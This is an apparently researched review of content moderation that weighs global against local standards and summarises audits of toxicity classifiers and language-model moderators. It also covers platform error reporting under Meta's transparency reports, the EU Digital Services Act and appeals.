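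The researchers collected 3,323 norms and classified each as universal or specific to a culture. The ban on torture counts as universal. One culture-specific norm is the Chinese dining rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, because doing so recalls a funeral ritual. Local researchers contributed or checked the culture-specific norms, and the universal ones came from human rights documents, medical ethics and existing safety tests.

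When models had to classify each norm as either local or universal, they rarely mistook a local norm for a universal one (under 8% of the time for every model). The opposite error varied more between models. Llama 4 Scout called a universal norm local 0.2% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 70% of the time. But when the researchers asked separately whether a norm belonged to each of several countries, some models tied about a third of the local norms to at least one wrong country. A few of these answers may be defensible, since neighbouring countries often share customs.

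Finally, the models had to assess statements that misstated where a norm applies, for instance by presenting a universal protection as one country's custom. One model mostly refused. The others accepted the mistake or added false guidance of their own in 29% to 51% of replies. They failed 44% to 87% of the time when a statement made a universal norm sound local, but only 2% to 17% of the time when it made a local custom sound universal.

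Models that classified norms accurately still made these mistakes. Six models classified at least 97% of norms correctly, yet each failed on more than 40% of the statements. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with taboos. In English, GPT-4o-mini answered 76% of direct questions about taboos correctly but gave unsafe replies to 71% of questions that hid a taboo in an ordinary request.

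A platform therefore shouldn't assume that its AI moderator will apply local knowledge just because the model can recite it. But *SCOPEBENCH* used only English, and another model, GPT-5.5, wrote the false statements and graded the replies. *SCOPEBENCH* also acknowledges that some philosophical and legal traditions dispute that any norms bind everyone. The test measures whether models follow the researchers' division between universal and local norms, and people who divide them differently would judge some replies differently.

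### The case for one standard

Supporters of a worldwide standard argue first that it treats users equally. If two users post the same threat, it seems unfair to delete one post and leave the other because they live in different countries. A common rule is also more predictable. Suppose someone in Egypt posts a joke about Germans, and people in Germany and Brazil read it. Under local standards, the platform must decide whether to apply the rules of the author's country, the target's or each reader's, and the author would have to know the rules of places they have never visited.

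Running many sets of rules is also difficult. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) reports the views of people who work in moderation. One participant saw it as a serious problem that "we can't have country- or culture-specific policies", but the group as a whole recognized that paying more attention to differences between people makes moderation harder to run on a large scale. Jiang and colleagues favour more local adaptation, but they also warn that too much of it could leave platforms with fragmented and inefficient rules.

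Another argument for one worldwide standard is that minorities need protection from the majority around them. Jiang and colleagues point out that some places accept death sentences for LGBTQ people, and that this acceptance doesn't make the punishment right. A classifier trained on majority labels could reproduce such views. If a minority makes up 5% of a country, a randomly chosen panel of five will include none of its members 77% of the time, and they will form a majority on about 0.1% of panels. A local standard based on the panels' majority votes would therefore almost always reflect other people's view of what the minority should tolerate.

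Many supporters of a common standard want to base it on international human rights law. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, a government may restrict expression only if the restriction passes three tests:

- Legality: the rule must be public and clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
- Legitimate aim: the rule must serve an aim on the treaty's list, which covers other people's rights and reputations, national security, public order, public health and public morals.
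- Necessity: the restriction must be needed for that aim and go no further than the aim requires.

Suppose a government asks a platform to remove every post that mocks its president. The request fails the necessity test in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, because the government could deal with false accusations without banning satire. It fails even though the rule may be clear and protecting a reputation is a permitted aim. The treaty binds governments, not companies, but in 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, urged platforms to base their rules on human rights law instead of each country's laws or their own commercial interests.

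On this view, ratings like those in D3CODE can't set the standard, because they record how offensive people find a comment, and people can be offended by speech that nobody needs to remove. Davani and colleagues agree that the ratings shouldn't decide policy. They write in their ethics statement that a group's tendency to call more content offensive doesn't necessarily mean the group should have different moderation rules.

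Defenders of local standards reply that identical wording doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If moderators understand sarcasm in one country but miss it in another, the same rule will lead to more mistakes in the second. A distant rule-maker may also fail to protect minorities because it doesn't recognize the insults their neighbours use. The results of applying the three tests in human rights law also depend on the place. For example, whether removing a slogan is necessary to prevent violence depends on what happened the last time people used it there. The treaty's mention of public morals also leaves room for local values, although the UN's Human Rights Committee has said that restrictions on moral grounds must not rest on a single tradition.

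### The case for local standards

Supporters of local standards argue that a post's meaning, its legality and the harm it can do all vary between places. A word may be an insult in one country and an ordinary name in another. The Arabic word "shaheed" has several meanings, but it is often translated simply as "martyr". Germany and Austria ban Holocaust denial because of their history, while many other countries don't. A platform that applies the German rule worldwide removes speech that is lawful elsewhere, but one that ignores the rule breaks German law.

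They also object that a supposedly global rule reflects the place where it was written. Jiang and colleagues observe that platforms often write policies in English from an American point of view and then translate them. Even a perfect translation would keep the original categories. Harms that American policy writers have never encountered may have no category, which would leave moderators without a rule to enforce. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey has the same weakness, because its list of 66 harms came from platforms' own rules.

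*Think Outside the Data* (2025) makes the objection more strongly and links it to the colonial history of Western control over knowledge and government. It cites Shahid and Vashistha, who argue that technology companies impose Western values as global standards. They say systems built on those standards often flag culturally appropriate posts from non-Western countries and miss posts that do harm there.

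The evidence about models partly supports this charge. In CREHate, GPT-4's answers matched the American labels most closely. Bui and colleagues tested five models that read both images and text. In 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input, the answers were closest to the American labels. In D3CODE, however, Perspective's scores correlated most strongly with the majority views of Latin America and the Arab countries. Davani and colleagues suggest that this happened because many paid labellers live in poorer countries. If so, a classifier can learn much of its standard from labellers elsewhere even when an American company writes the rules.

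People may also object to how a company applies its rule rather than to the rule itself. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, showed Arab labellers 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, and found a clear gap between how the labellers understood Facebook's standards and how the company had enforced them. Rewriting the standards for Arab countries wouldn't necessarily close such a gap.

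Those who favour one standard answer the charge of Western bias by pointing out that the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights included Peng-chun Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hansa Mehta of India, so human rights can't be dismissed as an American export. They add that a rule's origin doesn't settle whether it is a good rule. They also ask who gets to speak for a culture, since a government may present its own wishes as local values, and a dissident or a gay teenager in the same country is as local as the officials are. Davani and colleagues concede part of this point, warning that defining harm by a society's values can conflict with fairness to its marginalised members.

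Defenders of local standards can fairly answer that a local rule need not follow the government or a majority vote. A platform could write it with lawyers, community groups and minorities from the country concerned. But the platform would then have to choose whom to involve and whose view to follow. If a religious organization and an LGBTQ group in the same country disagree, the platform can't settle the matter by preferring the local view, because both groups are local.

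### One rule, applied with local knowledge

A middle position is to keep one rule but use local knowledge to apply it. For example, a platform could ban slurs against ethnic groups everywhere and have people in each country keep a list of the words that count as slurs, with notes on sarcasm, reclaimed uses and harmless meanings. A moderator elsewhere who finds an unfamiliar word would check the notes or send the post to someone who knows the language. The platform could also hide a post only in the countries where it is illegal, instead of deleting it everywhere.

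This arrangement fits the evidence on disagreements over meaning, since local knowledge could have helped with the Harlem joke and the Cologne meme. It also allows for the differences that Jiang and colleagues measured, because the platform could keep the same prohibitions everywhere and tell moderators in each country which harms to deal with first. Jiang and colleagues think uniform treatment may be advisable for content such as child exploitation, on which the countries agreed.

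Local values are hard to keep out of the process, even under this arrangement. A reviewer hired to explain what an insult means may also decide that its targets deserve it. The platform could limit this by asking the reviewer only narrow questions, such as whom a word refers to and whether people use it as an insult, and letting someone else decide whether the post breaks the rule. But if a program turned the answers into verdicts, the platform would have fact-based labels, which in Balagopalan's experiment were harsher than the verdicts of people who had read the rule.

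Better information also doesn't resolve disagreements over values. In *Multi3Hate*, American and Chinese labels matched on only 42% of the memes in the LGBTQ category, less than the 50% expected from coin flips. The category had only three of the 45 meme templates, all about transgender people, and misunderstandings may explain some of the gap. But even if reviewers in both countries fully understand a meme, they may still disagree about whether it is hateful. A platform must then either apply a single rule, which overrules one group of reviewers, or apply local rules, which leave the meme up in one country and take it down in the other.

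## Tests of what trained classifiers and language models have learned

A platform that buys a finished classifier rarely sees the labels used to train it, but can still audit the model by submitting texts that differ in one known respect and checking whether the rating changes. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) describes toxicity classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic. Only one word differs, so that word must have changed the rating. The auditor doesn't need a reference label for either sentence, as long as everyone agrees that the two deserve the same rating.

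### Harmless sentences that name a group

Jigsaw's own researchers were among the first to investigate this problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) worked with a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

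The researchers traced this to the mix of training examples. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. If the training set had the same share of toxic comments as their test set, 9.6%, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The same calculation gives about 6% for "heterosexual". When a word appears mostly in toxic comments in the training data, a model will tend to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

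All of those labels could have been correct, so relabelling the comments might have changed nothing. Dixon and colleagues instead added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. For each word, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of the texts containing it close to the toxic share overall. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages.

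They then tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by putting identity terms into templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything". They measured the gap between each term's wrongful-flag rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The targeted passages reduced the total by 29%, while the random ones increased it by 5%. The model remained about as good at ranking ordinary comments, with a ROC AUC of 0.959 instead of 0.960. Large differences between terms remained, and the method only helps with words that someone has put on the list.

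### A bias against a dialect

The labels given to text in dialect are themselves in doubt. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets often used to train classifiers. They used a program to estimate, from each tweet's vocabulary, how likely the tweet was to be in African American English. Tweets with higher estimates were more often labeled "offensive" in one collection (correlation 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35).

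The researchers trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it hadn't seen. The table shows how often the classifiers flagged tweets that the labellers had not put in the category.

| Training data | African American English | English typical of white users |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, category "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets, category "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

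The first classifier flagged almost half of the dialect tweets that even the labellers had considered inoffensive. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for the dialect tweets (94.3%) than for the others (87.5%). This is probably because labellers had called most of the dialect tweets in this collection offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would usually match the labels.

The first classifier showed the same pattern on other tweets. In a large collection sorted by dialect, it gave tweets in African American English an average 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 19% for tweets in English typical of white users. In another collection, where users had stated their own race, the averages were 20% for African American users and 14% for white users.

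Sap and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons assume the average tweet is no more offensive in one dialect than in the other. Their first collection of tweets also began with a search for terms from a hate speech database. Such a search will pick up many tweets containing reclaimed slurs, which may account for part of the correlation.

To test whether labellers were misreading the dialect, the researchers had people on Mechanical Turk label 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the likely race of its author. The table shows the answers for tweets in African American English.

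| What labellers were told | "Offensive to anyone" | "Offensive to you" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered the answers to the first question, but only information about race significantly lowered the answers to the second. Some labellers had probably mistaken ordinary phrases for insults and corrected themselves. Others may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues mention. About three-quarters of the labellers were white, and the experiment did not include a separate judgement from speakers of the dialect to show which answers were right.

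### Tests of one ability at a time

A single accuracy figure can hide a complete failure on one kind of post. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore wrote *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short test sentences divided into 29 tests that each check one ability. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from organizations that work on online hate. Several interviewees had seen systems remove posts that quoted abuse in order to condemn it.

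Each harmless sentence is a close variant of a hateful one. A classifier that relies only on hostile words will therefore flag both. The table shows some results for Perspective and SiftNinja, another commercial product.

| What the sentence does | Correct answer | Perspective correct | SiftNinja correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses hatred of a group | Hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Threatens a group | Hateful | 100.0% | 4.5% |
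| Mentions a group neutrally | Not hateful | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Uses a reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Quotes hate to denounce it | Not hateful | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Negates a hateful statement, as in "No [group] deserves to die" | Not hateful | 3.8% | 96.2% |

Perspective caught nearly all the open hostility but also flagged most of the sentences objecting to it. SiftNinja did well on most harmless sentences only because it flagged very little apart from slurs. Two research classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, also failed most of the tests on quotation and negation.

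*HateCheck* contains only clear cases. Five trained annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers removed the few that more than one annotator thought were mislabelled. The researchers also left out humour, because whether a joke is hateful depends on the reader's values. A classifier's failure is therefore hard to blame on a disputed label, but a good result doesn't show how the classifier handles contested posts.

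The correct answers also depend on the tests' definition of hate speech, which covers only protected groups, so "Death to all capitalists" counts as not hateful, although a platform that bans calls for violence would want to remove it. Some tests also don't transfer between languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, dropped the tests on reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent.

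### Real posts and photographs

A failure similar to the one on quoted abuse also occurs with real posts. Lee, Gligoric and colleagues studied posts from a social network for neighbourhoods in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (2024). Five widely used moderation systems, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism. People who report racist verbal abuse usually have to repeat some of it, or at least write about hostility and race.

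Human users disproportionately flagged these posts for removal too. A classifier trained on a platform's user reports would therefore learn to do the same. In a follow-up experiment, merely seeing such posts suppressed worsened Black Americans' view of the community.

Auditors can test image classifiers in much the same way. In 2023 two journalists working for the Guardian ran hundreds of photographs through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The tools tended to rate pictures of women, including pictures of exercise and medical examinations, as more sexually suggestive than comparable pictures of men. One of the journalists, a man, also photographed himself bare-chested and then wearing a bra. Microsoft's tool gave the first picture a score below 22% for being "racy" and the second a score of 97%.

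One man's photographs show that a bra can change the score, but they don't show why, and they prove little about how the tool treats women in general. Labellers may have judged ordinary pictures of women to be sexual, as they misjudged tweets in African American English. Or the training data may have contained few non-sexual pictures of bras, in which case the labels could be correct, as with the word "gay" on Wikipedia. The auditor needs to see the training data to tell whether the tool needs new labels or more non-sexual pictures of bras.

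### The history and closure of Perspective

Many of these audits used Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 after a collaboration with Wikimedia. It was fast and easy to use, and Jigsaw published more about it than most companies do about their moderation tools. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it. They point out that its failures are unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw let researchers study them, so the amount of criticism isn't evidence that it was worse than its competitors.

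Later audits found further inconsistencies. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues say that outsiders can measure such gaps but not explain them, because Jigsaw didn't document who labelled the data or how.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering each version. When Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to nontoxic and 232 changed from nontoxic to toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. An audit of such a service describes only the model in use on the day of the test. A platform that keeps its old threshold after the model changes may start removing far fewer posts without deciding to.

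Perspective also affected newer language models, because Google and others used it to remove supposedly toxic text from training data. Perspective flagged African American English and LGBTQ content too often, so the filter removed too much of it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the resulting models understand these communities less well. Researchers then often used Perspective to test how toxic the models' output was, but such a test can't reveal what the filter wrongly removed.

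As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running but is due to shut down at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and isn't offering customers direct help to move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to reanalyse those scores, but unless Jigsaw releases the model, they won't be able to test how changing a word in a sentence affects its score.

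### Seven systems and the same hateful sentences

The alternatives available to a platform looking for a replacement differ widely. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared Perspective with four general language models and two specialised moderation services, one each from OpenAI and the French company Mistral. They generated 958,500 hateful sentences by combining 125 groups with dozens of hostile phrases and, in most cases, a call for exclusion or harm. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so the wording couldn't account for differences between groups.

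On a scale from 0 to 1, scores averaged 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service, 0.57 for OpenAI's model GPT-4o and 0.51 for Perspective. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.42 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 for Mistral's. The systems agreed more closely about sexual orientation, race and gender than about education, social class or interest groups.

The gaps in scores exaggerate the disagreement about what to remove, because the systems use different scales. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's service flags a sentence at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so a score of 0.5 would lead to a flag only from OpenAI's. Perspective doesn't flag sentences, and its toxicity score was not designed to measure hate speech.

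Some of the disagreement also comes from the lack of a shared rule. The researchers gave the language models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see what standard each model would apply by default. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people without detailed guidelines also disagreed a lot. A platform that supplied its full policy might get verdicts that were closer together, but this study can't show how much closer.

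Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, also studied why models differ in detecting hate speech. They conclude that examining how a deployed model restricts speech is better than examining its safety training in isolation.

Fasching and Lelkes also generated hundreds of thousands of positive and neutral sentences. Most systems gave positive sentences about groups an average score below 0.02 when the sentences contained no slurs, but Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan a score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. The researchers count the high scores as false positives, but a platform that bans praise for violent racist groups would want those sentences flagged.

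The systems disagreed even more about sentences that put a slur into a compliment, such as "All [slur] are great people". For racial slurs, particularly those against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Whether such a sentence is acceptable depends on the speaker and the platform's policy on slurs, and the models had no information about either.

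### One text under three different rules

Platform rules often depend on what the user meant. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* gives the example of Instagram, which may allow people to share a hateful post if they make clear that they are doing so to challenge it. The classifier ToxicBERT, by contrast, flags a joking threat to kill a housemate over the dishes.

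Policy-reading moderators are supposed to do better, because the rule can specify whether to judge words or intentions. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models change their verdict when the rule changes. They gave each model the same text in three separate requests, each with a different criterion. The labels they treated as correct were again computed from GPT-4.1's scores out of 10, using the formulas in the table.

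| Criterion | A text breaks it if | Formula for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Surface wording | Sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant | Sensitive wording above 2 |
| Intention | The writer endorses or encourages sensitive behaviour | Harmful theme above 3, approval above 3, and approval more than 2 points above the score for criticism or neutral reporting |
| Usable instructions | The text gives guidance or details that someone could imitate | Harmful theme above 3, and either step-by-step guidance or vivid detail above 4 |

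Meta's model Llama 3.1 flagged a chatbot user's question about how to kill a person and get away with it under two criteria, one on intention and one on instructions. The question violates only the first, because it asks for a method without giving one.

Ordinary accuracy can hide a model's failure to apply the criterion it is given. Suppose 100 texts are each judged under two criteria, and the correct verdict is the same under both for 80 texts but different for the other 20. A model that ignores the criterion might judge the 80 correctly and give each of the other 20 the same verdict twice, which would be right once. It would then be right in 180 of its 200 verdicts, or 90%. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the two kinds of text separately and counted a pair of verdicts as correct only if both were right. The model in this example would score zero on the 20 texts.

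The next table gives the share of correct pairs for intention and instructions, first for online comments and then for messages between people and chatbots.

| Model | Comments, same verdict needed | Comments, different verdicts needed | Chatbot messages, same verdict needed | Chatbot messages, different verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 25% | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 29% | 59% | 17% |
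| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 28% | 43% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 31% | 56% | 15% |

On chatbot messages that needed different verdicts, the models got fewer pairs right than the 25% expected from two coin flips. A tendency to give the same verdict twice could explain this. All four models were at least 90% accurate on the same dataset's original labels, which combine several kinds of harm.

The low figures for comments have more than one cause. Gemini and GPT-5.2 missed most violations of the intention criterion, so they probably labeled many of these comments acceptable under both criteria. Llama caught 62% of those violations but got only 28% of the pairs right. It seems to have often flagged a hostile intention correctly but also wrongly flagged the comment as giving usable instructions.

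The models also had trouble with surface wording and intention when both criteria called for the same verdict, getting only 39% to 52% of those pairs right for comments. This seems to be mainly because they flagged mild swearing under the wording criterion, which explicitly allows brief or incidental use. For example, at least one model flagged "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day".

### How far to trust the computed labels

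The labels treated as correct were computed from GPT-4.1's scores, so some of the apparent mistakes may be GPT-4.1's own. To check this, five people with a background in language technology labelled 200 of the texts without seeing the scores. Their majority label matched the computed label for 82% of texts on wording, 84% on intention and 98% on instructions. Pairs of labellers agreed with each other less often, on average 70%, 71% and 83% of the time. The main pattern also held with stricter or more lenient cut-offs.

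These checks make it unlikely that wrong labels alone explain the models' low agreement with the labels. If 18% of the labels on wording were wrong, a perfect model would still match 82% of them, and none of the four models came close to 82% on the online comments. But the 200 texts came from four datasets and included extra cases where the criteria conflict, so the error rate could differ for comments alone.

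One comment gives a more specific reason to doubt the results on intention. It complains about the economic record and crime rate of Somali immigrants in Canada and asks why the country would want more of them. GPT-4.1 gave it 8 for harmful theme, 4 for approval and 0 for criticism or neutral reporting, which makes it a violation under the formula. The rule given to the models, however, was about endorsing or encouraging "real-world sensitive behaviours". The comment is hostile to an ethnic group, but it isn't obvious what behaviour it endorses. If a model called it acceptable, that answer may fit the written rule better than the formula's label does.

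The formula for instructions has a similar weakness, since vivid detail about a harmful subject can be enough for a violation. It could count a graphic news report of a murder as usable instructions even if nobody could learn a method from it. Nearly perfect agreement with the human majority suggests this rarely happened in the sample.

Other wordings of the three rules might also have produced different results, as the experiments on labelling questions suggest. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than those tested. But a platform can run the paired test on any model, using its own rules and examples that its own staff have labelled, which would remove the dependence on GPT-4.1.

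### Which failures have faded

The mistake that Dixon and colleagues found has largely disappeared from artificial tests of language models. Most of the systems that Fasching and Lelkes tested gave very low scores to friendly sentences about a group. Their training data contained far more text than the Wikipedia classifier's, and probably included many more harmless sentences with words like "gay". But the result doesn't cover every way of writing about identity. Lee and colleagues found that recent language models still disproportionately flagged people's accounts of racism.

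Language models' verdicts can also still depend on who is speaking. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and counted how often a model's verdict changed. Some verdicts changed, more often for some ethnicities than for others, though larger models were more stable. An earlier version of the paper (2024) used both explicit statements of ethnicity and implicit signs such as dialect, and concluded that the four models it tested handled dialects poorly.

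A model is sometimes right to change its verdict when it is given more information. A moderator judging a reclaimed slur needs to know the speaker's identity, and participants in the study by Chance and colleagues changed their answers when they learned it. An auditor first has to decide whether the added information should matter, because any change is a fault if it shouldn't, and a model that never changes its verdict is faulty if it should.

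The models' tendency to react to words rather than how they are used has lasted longest. Perspective and the BERT models flagged quoted abuse in *HateCheck*, and six years later Zhang and colleagues found that language models flagged mild, joking or quoted language even though the rule they were given made exceptions for it. The two tests used different texts and rules, so they can't show how much the failure has shrunk. Running current models on *HateCheck* would give a more direct comparison, but its sentences have been public for years and may be in the models' training data.

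### What artificial sentences leave out

Testing a classifier on artificial sentences can show that a word affects its scores, but not how often people write such sentences. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 84% of posts that quote abuse to denounce it, roughly Perspective's rate in *HateCheck*, and 1% of other acceptable posts. If 1,000 of a million acceptable posts quote abuse to denounce it, the platform will wrongly flag about 840 of them and about 10,000 others. Those 840 posts are only 8% of the mistakes, but a post that quotes abuse to denounce it is 84 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as another acceptable post. A platform trying to reduce its total errors could therefore give this audit result much lower priority than one trying to treat users fairly.

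The template sentences are also simpler than most of what people write. They don't contain coded insults, new slang or a history between two people. Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge this about their own test sentences, and the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work, reports that they are now comparing the models' outputs with people's perceptions of hate speech. Using real posts, as Lee and colleagues did, solves part of the problem, but the auditor then can't be sure which feature of a post caused the flag.

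The harm done by a measured bias may depend on how the platform uses the score. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" too highly. If a website deletes comments above a threshold, people will find it harder to discuss topics that involve the word. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" will appear sooner, and people who didn't use the word will wait longer.

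## Records from systems in use on large platforms

Most records of real moderation decisions come from the platforms, which decide what to remove and also which removals to count as mistakes.

### How Meta counts its mistakes

Since late 2025 Meta has published a precision figure for Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that labellers take a sample of the content Meta has acted on and judge whether each item broke the rules. Sometimes two people judge an item and a third breaks any tie. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision for that quarter at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the averages at about 91% and 92% at the end of June 2026, so by Meta's own count roughly one removal in twelve was wrong.

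Meta also says it wrongly removes fewer than one in 1,000 items that people post. This figure divides the same mistakes by a much larger number. Meta counts hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and an error rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items.

Precision covers only removals, so Meta separately estimates prevalence, which is how common violating material is on its platforms. The company loosened its enforcement in January 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, it then halved its enforcement mistakes in the US, while prevalence stayed much the same for most kinds of violation. But the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta partly attributed this rise to its efforts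 to make fewer mistakes.

Measured prevalence can also change when only the labelling has changed. The measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent increase to new reviewer training and procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Precision also depends on labelled samples, so a change in how labellers read the rules could raise or lower it even if the moderation system stayed the same.

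In the same report, Meta announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. In its next report, Meta credited language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. The models may well have found more of it, but some of the fall could come from the new way of measuring. If the AI that moderates and the AI that measures miss the same posts, prevalence will look lower than it is.

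### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that the law leaves "accuracy" open to interpretation. One platform could report the share of all its decisions that were right, while another could report its precision.

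Facebook reported to the EU a precision of 0.96 for the second half of 2025, which means that about 4% of its automated flags were wrong. Meta had said that about 10% of removals were wrong in the third quarter of that year. Both figures may be correct, because the EU report covers automated decisions in Europe, while the 10% figure covers most enforcement worldwide, including decisions by people.

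The largest platforms must also break down their accuracy figures by language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that many did not. The law requires this breakdown only for the official languages of EU countries, so even complete figures would leave out Arabic and Hebrew posts, including those made in France.

Other numbers in the reports give reason for caution. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Earlier studies cited by Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook, Instagram and X said in their reports that they relied heavily on fully automated moderation, but logged the corresponding decisions as not fully automated. Such inconsistencies can make it unclear which decisions an error rate for automated moderation covers.

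### What appeals can and can't show

Appeals are a useful check because they come from people outside the platform's measurement system. As mentioned earlier, platforms in the EU have reversed about 30% of the decisions that users appealed, but this is weak evidence of the overall error rate. For example, if a platform removes a million posts, users might appeal 20,000 of the removals. Even if the platform reviews every appeal correctly and reverses 6,000 removals, those reviews don't show how many of the other 980,000 were wrong.

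| | Most wronged users appeal | Few wronged users appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| Wrongful removals appealed and reversed | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Correct removals appealed and upheld | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Reversal rate among appeals | 30% | 30% |
| Error rate among all removals | 1% | 12% |

The platform receives the same appeals in both columns. To tell the two cases apart, it needs to know how many users did not appeal a wrong removal, and it can only find that out by checking a random sample of removals that nobody appealed.

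Reversals do set a minimum for the error rate, however. In the example, at least 6,000 of the million removals, or 0.6%, were wrong, even if the users who appealed were unrepresentative. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, uses this minimum to test whether a platform has kept its promises. Suppose a platform has promised that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, and it then reverses 47,000 out of a million. It has admitted an error rate of at least 4.7% and broken its promise. Some reversals may be gestures of goodwill, or may rest on evidence that the first reviewer didn't have. But the platform would still have exceeded 3% unless at least 17,000 of the reversals, about 36%, were of that sort.

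The test can show that a platform missed its target for errors, but it can't confirm that the platform met it. If the platform had reversed just 5,000 removals, its error rate might be low, or most users whose posts were wrongly removed might have given up on appealing. Comparisons between languages have the same problem, because if the appeal form is hard to understand in one language, its speakers will appeal less and the platform's decisions in that language will look more accurate. The DSA also doesn't require platforms to state a target in advance, so outsiders usually have none to test against.

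Here, the platform judges errors by its own standard. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the person who reviews the appeal shares the policy, training and tools of the system that made the original decision. An appeal will often correct a careless mistake, but it is less likely to help someone whose dialect the first reviewer misread if the second reviewer doesn't speak it either.

Reviewers outside the company can help with such cases. The DSA lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, hears cases about six platforms, including complaints about posts that a platform left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The European Commission has reported that in the first half of 2025 the independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.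 The platforms' overall error rate is probably lower, because very few users take a dispute that far, and those who do are likely to have unusually strong cases. Some bodies also decide for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the disputed post.

### When the reviewers went home in 2020

The pandemic created a rough natural experiment in March 2020, when platforms sent most of their human reviewers home within days and left more decisions to software. YouTube announced that it would remove some videos without human review and that it expected to remove some acceptable ones as a result, and its published figures changed quickly.

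| YouTube | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | About 166,000 | About 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | About 25% | About 50% |
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

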